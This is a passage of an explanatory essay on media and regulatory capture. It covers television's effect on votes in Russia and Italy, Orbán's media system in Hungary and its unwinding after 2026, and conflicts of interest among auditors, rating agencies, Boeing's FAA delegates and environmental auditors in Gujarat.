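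Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of the government's lost supporters probably stayed at home. In individual survey data, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition, even after the researchers accounted for how those people had intended to vote a month earlier.

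Several features of that election probably made the effect larger than usual. The government's party, Unity, was only a few months old, so voters had no habit of supporting it and little to go on except television. NTV was also the only national channel critical of the government, so its reports gave viewers more new information than they would have if other channels had been critical too. NTV was independent of the government but favoured its opponents, so the estimate includes the effect of a rival's campaigning as well as honest reporting. Places beyond NTV's reach may also have differed politically in ways the data did not record, which could bias the estimate.

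Putin also did not necessarily gain 8.9 points by taking over the channel. Russian viewers who knew about the takeover could discount what they heard, as left-leaning Italians did when RAI 1 changed hands. But Russians had fewer alternatives, because they had lost the only national channel of its kind, while Italians who distrusted RAI 1 could switch to RAI 3.

### How far television moves votes

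The Russian estimate is several times the Italian one, but it measures the effect of critical news in a single campaign, while the Italian one measures the effect of a few additional years of entertainment with no news. Neither study measures what a leader gains by controlling every channel. The closest test is probably the 2006 Italian election, which Berlusconi narrowly lost after five years in which his own network supported him and RAI 1 favoured his government.

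Together, the results suggest that control of a major channel can shift the national vote by between one and nine points. That is enough to decide a close election, and in Italy's district system a shift of about one point was worth dozens of seats. It would not keep a government in power if most voters had turned against it. Controlling a channel is more useful to a leader who can also remove the alternatives, since the Italian evidence shows that viewers seek them out.

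All of these numbers come from a time when a few broadcasters reached almost everyone. Italy's television market opened up only when digital broadcasting arrived from 2008. People with many more sources can avoid a captured channel more easily, but they can also settle on sources that never contradict them. A captor would then reach fewer people but might influence them more strongly. Economists also can no longer use terrain to find comparable towns with and without access, because people on both sides of a ridge can watch the same video online.

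Bias has become harder to observe. Italy's regulator could time politicians' speeches on RAI 1 because every viewer saw the same bulletin. Social media feeds differ from one user to the next, and a chatbot can fit its argument to one person in a private conversation. Italian viewers changed channels after 2001 because they could tell that RAI 1's coverage had shifted. People who cannot see what others are shown will find it harder to notice that their news has changed, so they may have no reason to look elsewhere.

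## Hungary, 2010–2026: appointments, purchases and state advertising

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. Orbán therefore had little need for an armed raid and an arrest like those that preceded the takeover of NTV in Russia. His government wrote new media laws and filled the posts those laws created, friendly businessmen bought private outlets, and state-owned companies supported those outlets with advertising. The arrangement lasted until 12 April 2026, when an opposition party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority.

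### The Media Council and public broadcasting

The 2010 media law set up a regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority, which could fine companies for news coverage it considered unbalanced or immoral. Its Media Council awarded broadcasting licences and could block mergers. Journalists objected at once. According to VideoWeek (2021), a trade publication, the newspaper *Népszava* printed a blank front page, and presenters on state radio who criticised the law on air promptly lost their jobs.

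Parliament elected the council's members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. A two-thirds requirement normally forces rival parties to agree on names, but Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats by itself and nominated every member. They included former municipal councillors, political advisers and Fidesz communications directors, according to CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026), part of a regular European survey of media pluralism. The long terms also meant they would stay in office if Fidesz lost an election.

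No independent body chose the managers of public television and radio either. Krisztina Balogh, who reported for public television from 2016 to 2018, has written that editors demanded news that fitted the government's narrative. Reuters reported in *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) that editors once asked her to find a doctor who would say on camera that migrants were dangerous because they spread disease. The national news agency, MTI, gave its reports to other outlets for free. A small newsroom could save money by using them instead of sending its own reporter, so the government's version of events could reach readers who never watched state television.

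### From one friendly owner to several

Until 2015, the most important private media owner on Orbán's side was Lajos Simicska, his former college roommate. Simicska's group owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and bought several billboard companies in 2009. His business partner bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid, in 2011. In February 2015, several leading journalists at *Magyar Nemzet* resigned on the same day, some to join the state media. Simicska insulted Orbán in a series of interviews that month.

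In Besley and Prat's model, a government saves money when a few owners hold many outlets. The quarrel exposed a risk that the model leaves out. An owner with two newspapers and a large share of the country's billboards can do a lot of damage if he changes sides. After 2015 the friendly outlets went to several people with no direct business ties to one another. A government commissioner bought TV2, one of the two main commercial channels. A group connected to a cousin of the central bank's governor bought Origo, one of the two leading news sites. The mayor of the village where Orbán has his weekend home bought several local dailies in October 2016.

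*Népszabadság*, the leading left-wing daily, closed that same month. Its owners cited financial losses. In ČT24's *Některá ožívají, jiná strádají. Změna vlády v Maďarsku otřásla i médii* (2026), the newspaper's deputy editor, Gábor Horváth, calls the closure a political decision and links it to the paper's frequent articles about corruption. Both explanations could be true, because state-owned companies had moved most of their advertising elsewhere after 2010, and a government that takes away a newspaper's income can help create the losses later used to justify closing it.

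In 2018 Orbán's allies brought the scattered outlets together again. Owners donated their companies to a new foundation, KESMA, which ended up with nearly 500 outlets, including every regional newspaper. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic interest. The owners took no payment, so they probably never regarded the companies as ordinary investments. The foundation may have been a response to the quarrel with Simicska, since it has no shareholder who could take the newspapers with him if he fell out with Orbán.

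Purchases continued into 2025, when the Swiss company Ringier sold most of its Hungarian business to Indamédia, which CMPF describes as affiliated with the government.

### What advertising bought

Hungarian governments before Orbán's also bought advertising, but *Censorship without censors captured media* (2014), by the Hungarian watchdog Mertek Media Monitor, shows that the recipients changed. In 2008 foreign-owned outlets with large audiences received the most. *Metropol*'s share of state advertising in daily newspapers rose from 12.8 percent that year, when it was Swedish-owned, to 49 percent in 2012, under a new owner.

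A government could defend such a shift by saying that it wanted to reach different readers. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) tests whether market reasons could explain it. According to the study's 2017 working paper, a commercial data company supplied monthly advertising records from 1994 to 2016, and the analysis concentrated on the 500 largest private advertisers, the 200 largest state-owned firms (such as the national lottery and the utilities) and 470 government agencies. Private firms want to reach customers, so their choices show roughly what each outlet was worth to advertisers. If state-owned firms suddenly favoured an outlet when its owner or the government changed, and private firms did not, the outlet's audience cannot easily explain the difference.

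| Event | Share of state-owned firms' advertising | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's partner buys *Metropol*, 2011 | *Metropol*'s share of print advertising rose from 20% to 50% in one month | Little change |
| Fidesz wins the 2010 election | Share of billboard advertising on Simicska's billboards rose from 30% to over 80% | Stayed below 30% |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out, 2015 | Share of print advertising in his two dailies fell from 60% to 20% | No change |

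Comparing the main left-wing and right-wing dailies, Szeidl and Szucs found that right-wing governments moved state-owned firms' advertising towards the right-wing paper by 37 percentage points relative to private firms' advertising. Under left-wing governments, state-owned firms' choices roughly matched those of private firms. Billboards give the clearest evidence of motive because they have no editorial line, whereas a government might support a conservative newspaper because it shares the paper's values.

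In return, the outlets covered the government more favourably. Szeidl and Szucs measured the share of online articles that dealt with corruption scandals. While Simicska was on good terms with Orbán, *Magyar Nemzet* ran few such articles. After the two men quarrelled, its share rose to the much higher level of the left-wing daily. After Origo was sold in 2016, its coverage of corruption fell relative to that of Index, a rival site of similar size.

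An owner who admired the government might have ignored the scandals without being paid. In the 2021 article, Szeidl and Szucs use a model to separate the effect of an owner's ideology from that of the exchange of favours, and find that both mattered. Advertising also affected who the owners were, because it made newspapers and websites more profitable for investors on the government's side than for anyone else. This part of the study depends more on the model's assumptions than the advertising figures do.

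The working paper puts Besley and Prat's τ, the government's cost per unit of benefit to an outlet, at about 1.9 for Hungary. The extra cost arose because state firms bought advertising in places that served them badly. The firms bore that cost rather than Fidesz, so this inefficient method of payment was quite cheap for the people who used it.

*State Aid Complaint against Hungary*, a submission to the European Commission, notes that a large part of state advertising money came from state-owned firms, and that from 2014 private agencies placed the government's own advertisements. It argues that the government still controlled the spending, since so many separate bodies made such similar choices. By the end of this period, pro-Fidesz outlets were receiving up to 90 percent of state advertising revenue, according to a Mérték study cited in KSAT's *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting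 after Orbán's defeat* (2026).

### The auditor

The State Audit Office checks public spending and political parties' finances. László Domokos, a former Fidesz member of parliament, became its president in 2010. In December 2017, four months before an election, the office found that Jobbik, then a leading opposition party, had rented billboards for less than the market price, and it treated the discount as an illegal donation. Jobbik had to pay 331 million forints and lost the same amount in state subsidy. The office also found against several smaller opposition parties. It said it was applying the party finance law, which forbids such discounts. Critics mainly objected that parties could not appeal its findings in court, so no judge would review its estimate of the billboards' value.

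The billboards belonged to Simicska, who by then was supporting Jobbik against Orbán. Szeidl and Szucs found that in the 2010 and 2014 elections, Fidesz placed a larger share of its billboard advertising with his companies than private firms did, while other parties placed a smaller share. They conclude that the companies were subsidising Fidesz's campaign and rationing space for its rivals. If they are right, Fidesz had enjoyed a discount similar to the one that cost Jobbik its money, and the State Audit Office did poorly at treating allies and opponents equally.

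### The figure of 80 percent

Descriptions of Orbán's Hungary usually include the estimate that his party, Fidesz, controlled about 80 percent of the media. *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010–2025* (2026), by Mérték Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab, uses this figure for direct or indirect control. The estimate goes back to a 2019 calculation by Mérték, in which pro-government companies and the public broadcaster together accounted for about 78 percent of the revenue of outlets that cover news and public affairs.

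The 80 percent figure therefore measures money, including the large sums the state itself paid to public television and radio, and not the share of the news Hungarians saw that came from the government. Several independent sites, the large commercial broadcaster RTL and the weekly *HVG* kept wide audiences throughout. Influence is also hard to infer from reach when people distrust what they read. In a 2025 survey that CMPF cites, only 22 percent of Hungarians said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share in any country assessed.

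### The government's own account

Orbán's government denied putting pressure on the media and said that Hungary met European standards. Its supporters had long argued that the left dominated the press after communism and that conservative investors were restoring a balance. Szeidl and Szucs's figures give the first claim some support. In 2000, left-connected papers had 33 percent of the print market, measured by private advertising, and right-connected papers had 3 percent. But the left's share had fallen to 11 percent by 2006, four years before Orbán returned to office, partly because new independent papers had entered the market. The second claim is weaker, since a government that only wanted balance would have had no reason to withdraw state advertising from *Magyar Nemzet*, a conservative newspaper, when its owner quarrelled with the prime minister.

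The government also treated outlets it did not control more harshly than its denial suggests. A 2023 law created a Sovereignty Protection Office, which investigated foreign funding of the media and repeatedly targeted the news sites Átlátszó and 444. In November 2025 the office announced an investigation of Telex, another independent site. The authorities began criminal proceedings against the owner of the company that publishes the news site 24.hu. They also filed an espionage complaint against the investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi, who left for Poland. Police dropped the complaint two weeks after the 2026 election.

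### Why Fidesz lost

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026 and Fidesz won 52, according to N1's *Prvih šest mjeseci Magyarove vlasti*. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, is a conservative former ally of Orbán who reinvented himself as an opponent of corruption.

The electoral system accounts for some of that margin. Hungarians elect 106 members in single districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the rules then add some of the winners' surplus votes to their party's national list. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats this way with about 45 percent of the list vote. Orbán's majority had written these rules, but in 2026 they helped Tisza win enough seats to rewrite the constitution. They are a poor explanation for Orbán's defeat, because he had won three elections under them.

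Reuters reports that voters had grown tired of corruption allegations and a stagnant economy. A government can hide corruption more easily than a stagnant economy. Someone who read only Origo might never have learned of a scandal, but could still notice that their wages had stopped buying more. Independent outlets kept reporting the scandals, and without them Magyar would have had less to campaign on. However, they had also reported on corruption before the elections of 2018 and 2022, which Fidesz won.

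Television had largely shut Magyar out, but he could reach voters through social media. When state television and radio finally interviewed him after the vote, he demanded to know why they had not invited him before. Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), part of its annual survey of news habits, describes a social-media campaign by Tisza and an "AI-fuelled" one by Fidesz. The ruling party's advantage online had also shrunk. Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture* argues that the captured newspapers and channels were losing their audiences, like older media everywhere, and that Fidesz's allies had built Megafon, a network of young influencers, to compensate. Megafon relied on paid promotion, and in late 2025 Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union.

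Some voters also turned against the media system. In the first days of 2026, posters appeared in Budapest showing the faces of pro-government journalists and the line "They lie to you with your money", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* (2026).

Economists have not had time to measure these causes separately, as they did with television in Italy and Russia. But the government's hold on the media was about as strong in 2026 as in 2022, so something else must explain the different result. The most likely explanations are the weak economy and the arrival of a rival whom conservative voters could accept. Social media probably mattered mainly because it let that rival reach them. The 2026 election was not close, so its result is consistent with the Italian and Russian estimates, which suggest that control of television can decide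 a close race.

### How quickly the system came apart

Much of Orbán's media system changed before the new government passed any law. TV2 dismissed its news director and cancelled its main news programme, whose presenters had endorsed Orbán. TV2's owner blamed the "erosion of its brand". Index, which had become a pro-Orbán site, removed its editor after admitting that a document it had published as Tisza's secret plan to raise taxes was not the party's economic plan. State television's evening news became more balanced within a week of the vote, before Magyar took office, according to the think tank Republikon. Megafon's influencers published far fewer videos.

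Owners and editors who had backed Orbán out of conviction would presumably have kept supporting him in opposition, as Berlusconi's channels did for him in Italy. The speed of the change, within weeks of Orbán's defeat, suggests that many owners and editors had supported him for money or out of fear. Their outlets may be just as ready to please the next government.

Magyar had promised to end state advertising in KESMA's outlets, and the money soon stopped. Some pro-Fidesz outlets closed and others cut staff. ČT24 reports that daily newspapers have almost vanished from news-stands. *Népszabadság*, however, returned as a weekly exactly ten years after its closure, with half its former staff. Fakti's *Hungary*, a report from *HVG*'s newsroom, finds that independent journalists are relieved but must compete harder for attention, partly because Magyar publishes his own news on social media every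 day. Outlets that relied on donations have lost supporters who gave mainly to oppose Orbán.

### The new rules

Parliament passed Tisza's media law in June 2026 by 145 votes to 39. Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria* sets out the main provisions. A nine-member Independent Public Media Council now oversees public broadcasting. The governing party, the opposition and professional media organisations each nominate three members, and nobody who has held party office in the previous five years may serve. The council chooses the directors of public broadcasting and of MTI, which is again a separate company, and must commission an outside audit of their content every year. From 2028 parliament will set their budgets three years at a time, which should make it harder to cut their funding as punishment for their coverage.

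The Media Council, which also regulates private broadcasters, now has a president, three members nominated by the governing party and three nominated by the opposition. On 22 September parliament chose Gábor Polyák, a media scholar, as president. According to ABC Color's *Hungría elige a un profesor crítico con Orbán* (2026), Polyák said he had actively supported opposition parties on press freedom issues since 2022.

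Polyák's authority will stop taking money from the central budget in 2027 and fund itself from licence fees, frequency auctions and other income. It also expects a new National Press Fund to invite its first applications early that year, as Portfolio reports in *Új sajtótámogatási rendszer indulhat Magyarországon* (2026). The fund could help newspapers that have lost donors, but a public body will again decide which newspapers receive money, so who sits on its panels will matter a great deal.

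European law now covers many of the methods Orbán used. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires governments to distribute state advertising by objective and transparent criteria, outlets to disclose their owners, and authorities reviewing media mergers to consider the effect on pluralism. Hungary was the only member state to vote against the act and then challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice (MediaLaws, *From media capture to rebuilding media pluralism in Hungary*). The European Commission opened a case against Hungary on 11 December 2025. Its grounds include state advertising, ownership, public broadcasting and the independence of the regulator, according to the monitoring project Media Freedom Rapid Response (2025).

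The case came four months before the election, too late to affect it. As an EU regulation, the act applies in every member state without national legislation, but national bodies have to enforce much of it, and in Hungary the responsible regulator was the Media Council. The act will therefore probably do more to prevent capture than to reverse it.

### Whether the repairs repeat the capture

Magyar's government took back the media using some of the methods Orbán had used to seize them. It used its two-thirds majority to dismiss the old Media Council before its members' terms ended. The June bill removed the heads of public media and put a minister, Zoltán Tarr, in charge until their successors took over, as Lengyel (2026) reports in *Benyújtotta a közmédia átalakítását célzó törvénycsomagot a Tisza, itt vannak a részletek*. The government also took public news programmes off the air temporarily,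 showing viewers a black screen with an apology for years of lying.

Orbán's record includes an awkward precedent. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken European law by ending the data protection commissioner's term early during a reorganisation. Fixed terms cannot protect regulators if a new majority may remove them by redesigning their offices.

The government's best reply is that fixed terms were keeping the capture in place. If Magyar had waited for the terms of Fidesz's appointees to end, they could have supervised broadcasters for years after voters had rejected the party that chose them. He also had more legal authority than Poland's new government did in 2023, because he could pass a statute. The Polish government expected a hostile president to veto a new media law, so it used the state's rights as shareholder to replace the managers of public television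 and then put the broadcaster into liquidation. Magyar's statute also gives opposition parties seats that Orbán never gave them, and the news returned with new editorial rules and a balanced choice of guests.

Observers have mostly accepted this argument, with conditions. Thirteen press-freedom organisations visited Hungary and found significant progress, according to 444's *Elégedett a kezdeti médiareformokkal a magyar helyzetet vizsgáló nemzetközi delegáció* (2026), but they want further safeguards against political interference. They also complain that the security services still refuse to show journalists files on political surveillance since 2010. When the bill was still a draft, Serdült warned in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* (2026) that several of its rules could be abused to undermine newsrooms. That worry has proved reasonable, since Magyar intervened in two public-media appointments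 and the original decisions then changed, according to a monitoring report cited by N1. Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, criticises the government's haste and confrontational style but credits Magyar with being willing to admit mistakes and reconsider failed nominations.

Polyák's first rulings offer some evidence of how the new regulator treats friends and enemies. In November 2026 his council ordered TV2 to publish a statement because its news had presented a Tisza survey as a petition for Ukraine's entry into the EU, although respondents could answer yes or no. It ordered the successor of the old public broadcaster to do the same, because newsreaders had added their own opinions to political news twelve times in three days. Both rulings favour the party now in power, though a court had ordered the council to reopen the proceedings. Portfolio's *„Ennek vége*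 (2026) reports that the council also examined the hostile interviews state media gave Magyar after the election and found no breach of the law. A regulator bent on pleasing the prime minister could have found one. A better test will come when the council has to judge a broadcaster that favours Tisza.

The appointments are more worrying because members of the Media Council still need the votes of two-thirds of the legislators present, and Tisza alone has enough to reject anyone the opposition nominates. It did so in September and again on 13 October, when parliament turned down the nominees of Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, and both parties walked out (Infostart, *Lezajlott a szavazás a Médiatanács tagjairól*, 2026). Parliament approved only one opposition candidate, nominated by the small far-right party Mi Hazánk, which left two of the opposition's three seats empty. Tisza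 may have had good reasons to object to the two rejected nominees, but the law entitles the opposition to equal representation while letting the government decide which opposition nominees are seated. The party nominees' terms end when the next parliament meets. If no party has two-thirds by then, the government and the opposition will have to agree on names under the same rule or leave their seats empty.

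## Auditors and rating agencies paid by the firms they judge

A company can usually hire its own auditor, whereas Orbán's party needed a parliamentary majority to put one of its former members in charge of Hungary's State Audit Office. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they know of, the audited party directly hires the auditor. A paying client that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, so the ordinary fee gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even without a bribe.

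Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that "if you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor who agrees to everything could end up in jail. Auditors therefore have to weigh the client's future fees against the risk of a scandal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit firm makes a profit of 5 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years. If it refuses to approve the accounts, it loses the client and 50 in profit. If it approves them, there is a one in twenty chance of a scandal that costs it 1,200, an expected loss of 60, so it does better to refuse. If the firm also makes 5 a year from selling the client consulting services, refusing would cost it 100, and it does better to approve. The firm has this incentive even though the client hasn't paid for approval and the consulting may be useful.

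### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given it a clean opinion every year. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing and helped design its most complicated transactions, so its auditors were checking work that their own colleagues had sold to Enron.

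Many of those transactions used separate entities that kept debts and losses off Enron's balance sheet. Some involved private funds run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who profited when the funds did business with Enron. In May 1999 an Andersen accounting specialist, Benjamin Neuhausen, wrote to David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, that the plan for these funds meant "conflicts galore". Duncan replied that he couldn't agree more, but he asked only that Enron's chief executive and board approve the plan, which they did.

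Andersen's partners knew Enron's accounts were risky and put the company in the "maximum" risk category in their 1999 and 2000 client reviews. Fourteen senior partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and Enron's aggressive accounting, and decided to keep the client. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

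In October 2001 Enron announced it had overstated shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Andersen had recommended the accounting method that caused the overstatement, and later decided that the method broke the rules. In April 2002 Enron said it expected to write down its assets by another $14 billion, and that errors or irregularities might have inflated their value.

Andersen therefore failed less at finding problems than at reporting them to investors, who saw only its clean opinion. Duncan wrote in his notes for a February 1999 meeting with Enron's audit committee that many of the company's practices "push limits", and a colleague's lawyer confirmed that Duncan had told the directors this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, did not remember those words and testified that the auditors had usually expressed comfort.

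It is harder to prove that the fees caused this. Antle warned at the time that nobody had enough information to tell. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, Duncan could have approved the accounts in good faith. Bass's removal is better evidence of capture, because Enron asked for it.

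Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The risk of such a severe loss had not deterred the partners, probably because they thought it was remote. According to a summary of their February 2001 meeting, they believed they had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a private non-profit oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. In the example above, these changes raise the chance of a costly penalty and remove most of the consulting profit. But companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had testified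 in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. This would have limited how much future income an auditor could lose by refusing a client, but Congress left it out of the act.

The Senate subcommittee wanted a committee of each company's directors to hire and fire the auditor. This would take the decision away from the managers who prepare the accounts, though it would have helped little at Enron. Jaedicke told a senator that he had never known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, and that they "would not last very long if they did that".

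### Ratings of mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and AAA is the highest rating. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Issuers want high ratings because high ratings lower their borrowing costs. Regulations increase the demand for high ratings by restricting many pension funds and money market funds to bonds rated above a certain level.

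Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold securities backed by the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into layers, or tranches, and the lower tranches took the first losses, which gave the top tranche a cushion known as credit enhancement. Rating agencies decided how large the cushion had to be for the top tranche to be rated AAA. Suppose one agency demands a cushion of $20 million on a $100 million pool and another demands $15 million. The bank can sell $80 million of AAA securities with the first agency's rating and $85 million with the second's, so it will usually hire the second. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" and that issuers did choose agencies this way.

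The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest credit rating agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with the increase coming mostly from rating complex securities. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

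Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006, and the agencies began mass downgrades in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 collateralised debt obligations, which often repackaged such securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts 36,346 tranches of complex securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. The Senate subcommittee's final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concludes that the downgrades helped cause the market for subprime mortgage securities to collapse.

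Downgrades on this scale show only that the ratings were wrong. Internal evidence suggests that the agencies did more than make the honest mistake about house prices that many investors made. According to Insurance Journal (2011), Senate investigators released documents showing that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own staff's warnings about the mortgage market. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than it used in its ratings.

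### Why more competition made ratings worse

Policymakers often suggested more competition as a way to improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this idea on corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the market, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether the two older agencies' ratings changed most where Fitch gained most.

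In industries where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings moved closer to AAA and became a poorer guide to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

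Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's profits or demand for debt. They also found that defaults were no harder to predict from accounting figures in the industries where Fitch had grown. These checks make competition the most likely explanation, but they do not prove it.

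Unlike the news outlets in Besley and Prat's model, a rating agency that exposes a bad bond doesn't gain a paying audience, because investors don't pay for ratings. It may also lose the issuer's business. A new competitor gives issuers another agency to hire. It also lowers the future profits that an agency protects by being accurate, which weakens the main restraint on agencies. Becker and Milbourn point out that this restraint is already slow, since defaults are rare and can come years after the rating.

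The pressure was probably stronger for mortgage securities. S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so companies rarely dropped either of them. But a bank with a pool of mortgages could hire whichever agency required the smallest cushion against losses.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it liked. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 changed little about who pays, according to Insurance Journal. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank agencies by how accurate their ratings turned out to be.

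### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

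After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority's staff on the House transportation committee found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA.

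This is capture through expertise, because the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the aircraft were new and dangerous. It could easily overlook a system that Boeing described as a minor change. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so in those cases someone at the agency had known enough to object.

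There is still a good case for delegation. The engineers who design an aircraft know it better than any inspector. If the FAA checked everything itself, it would have to hire a large engineering staff, probably from the same manufacturers, or certify aircraft much more slowly. Delegating routine checks lets it save its own experts for the difficult ones. Manufacturers also have strong reasons to avoid crashes. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the FAA said its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the system was not broken but could improve.

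These arguments are convincing for familiar parts with a long safety record, but weaker when the manufacturer also decides what counts as familiar, as Boeing in effect did with MCAS. The FAA could delegate most of the testing and still make that decision itself.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative to having clients pay their auditors, working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' licences for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile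 plant. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that proved to be subject to the audit rule. The researchers randomly put about half of them, 233 plants, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
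- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check how accurate the auditors' reports were under both systems.

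Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

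The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. Those plants had the most reason to cut, because the regulator closed plants, threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where it found pollution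 above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the 0.21 difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

### What made the auditors honest

The sample was too small to test random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and accuracy pay separately. Every plant under the new system got all four, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

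Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses started. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump.

The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent the readings. If the plant still picks its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with checks. A central pool doesn't solve this, because auditors who want more work will still try to please the plants that choose them. A government that copied only the cheapest part could easily see no improvement in its audits.

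Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The reform lasted only two years, and they warn that the people rechecking the readings might eventually collude with auditors too.

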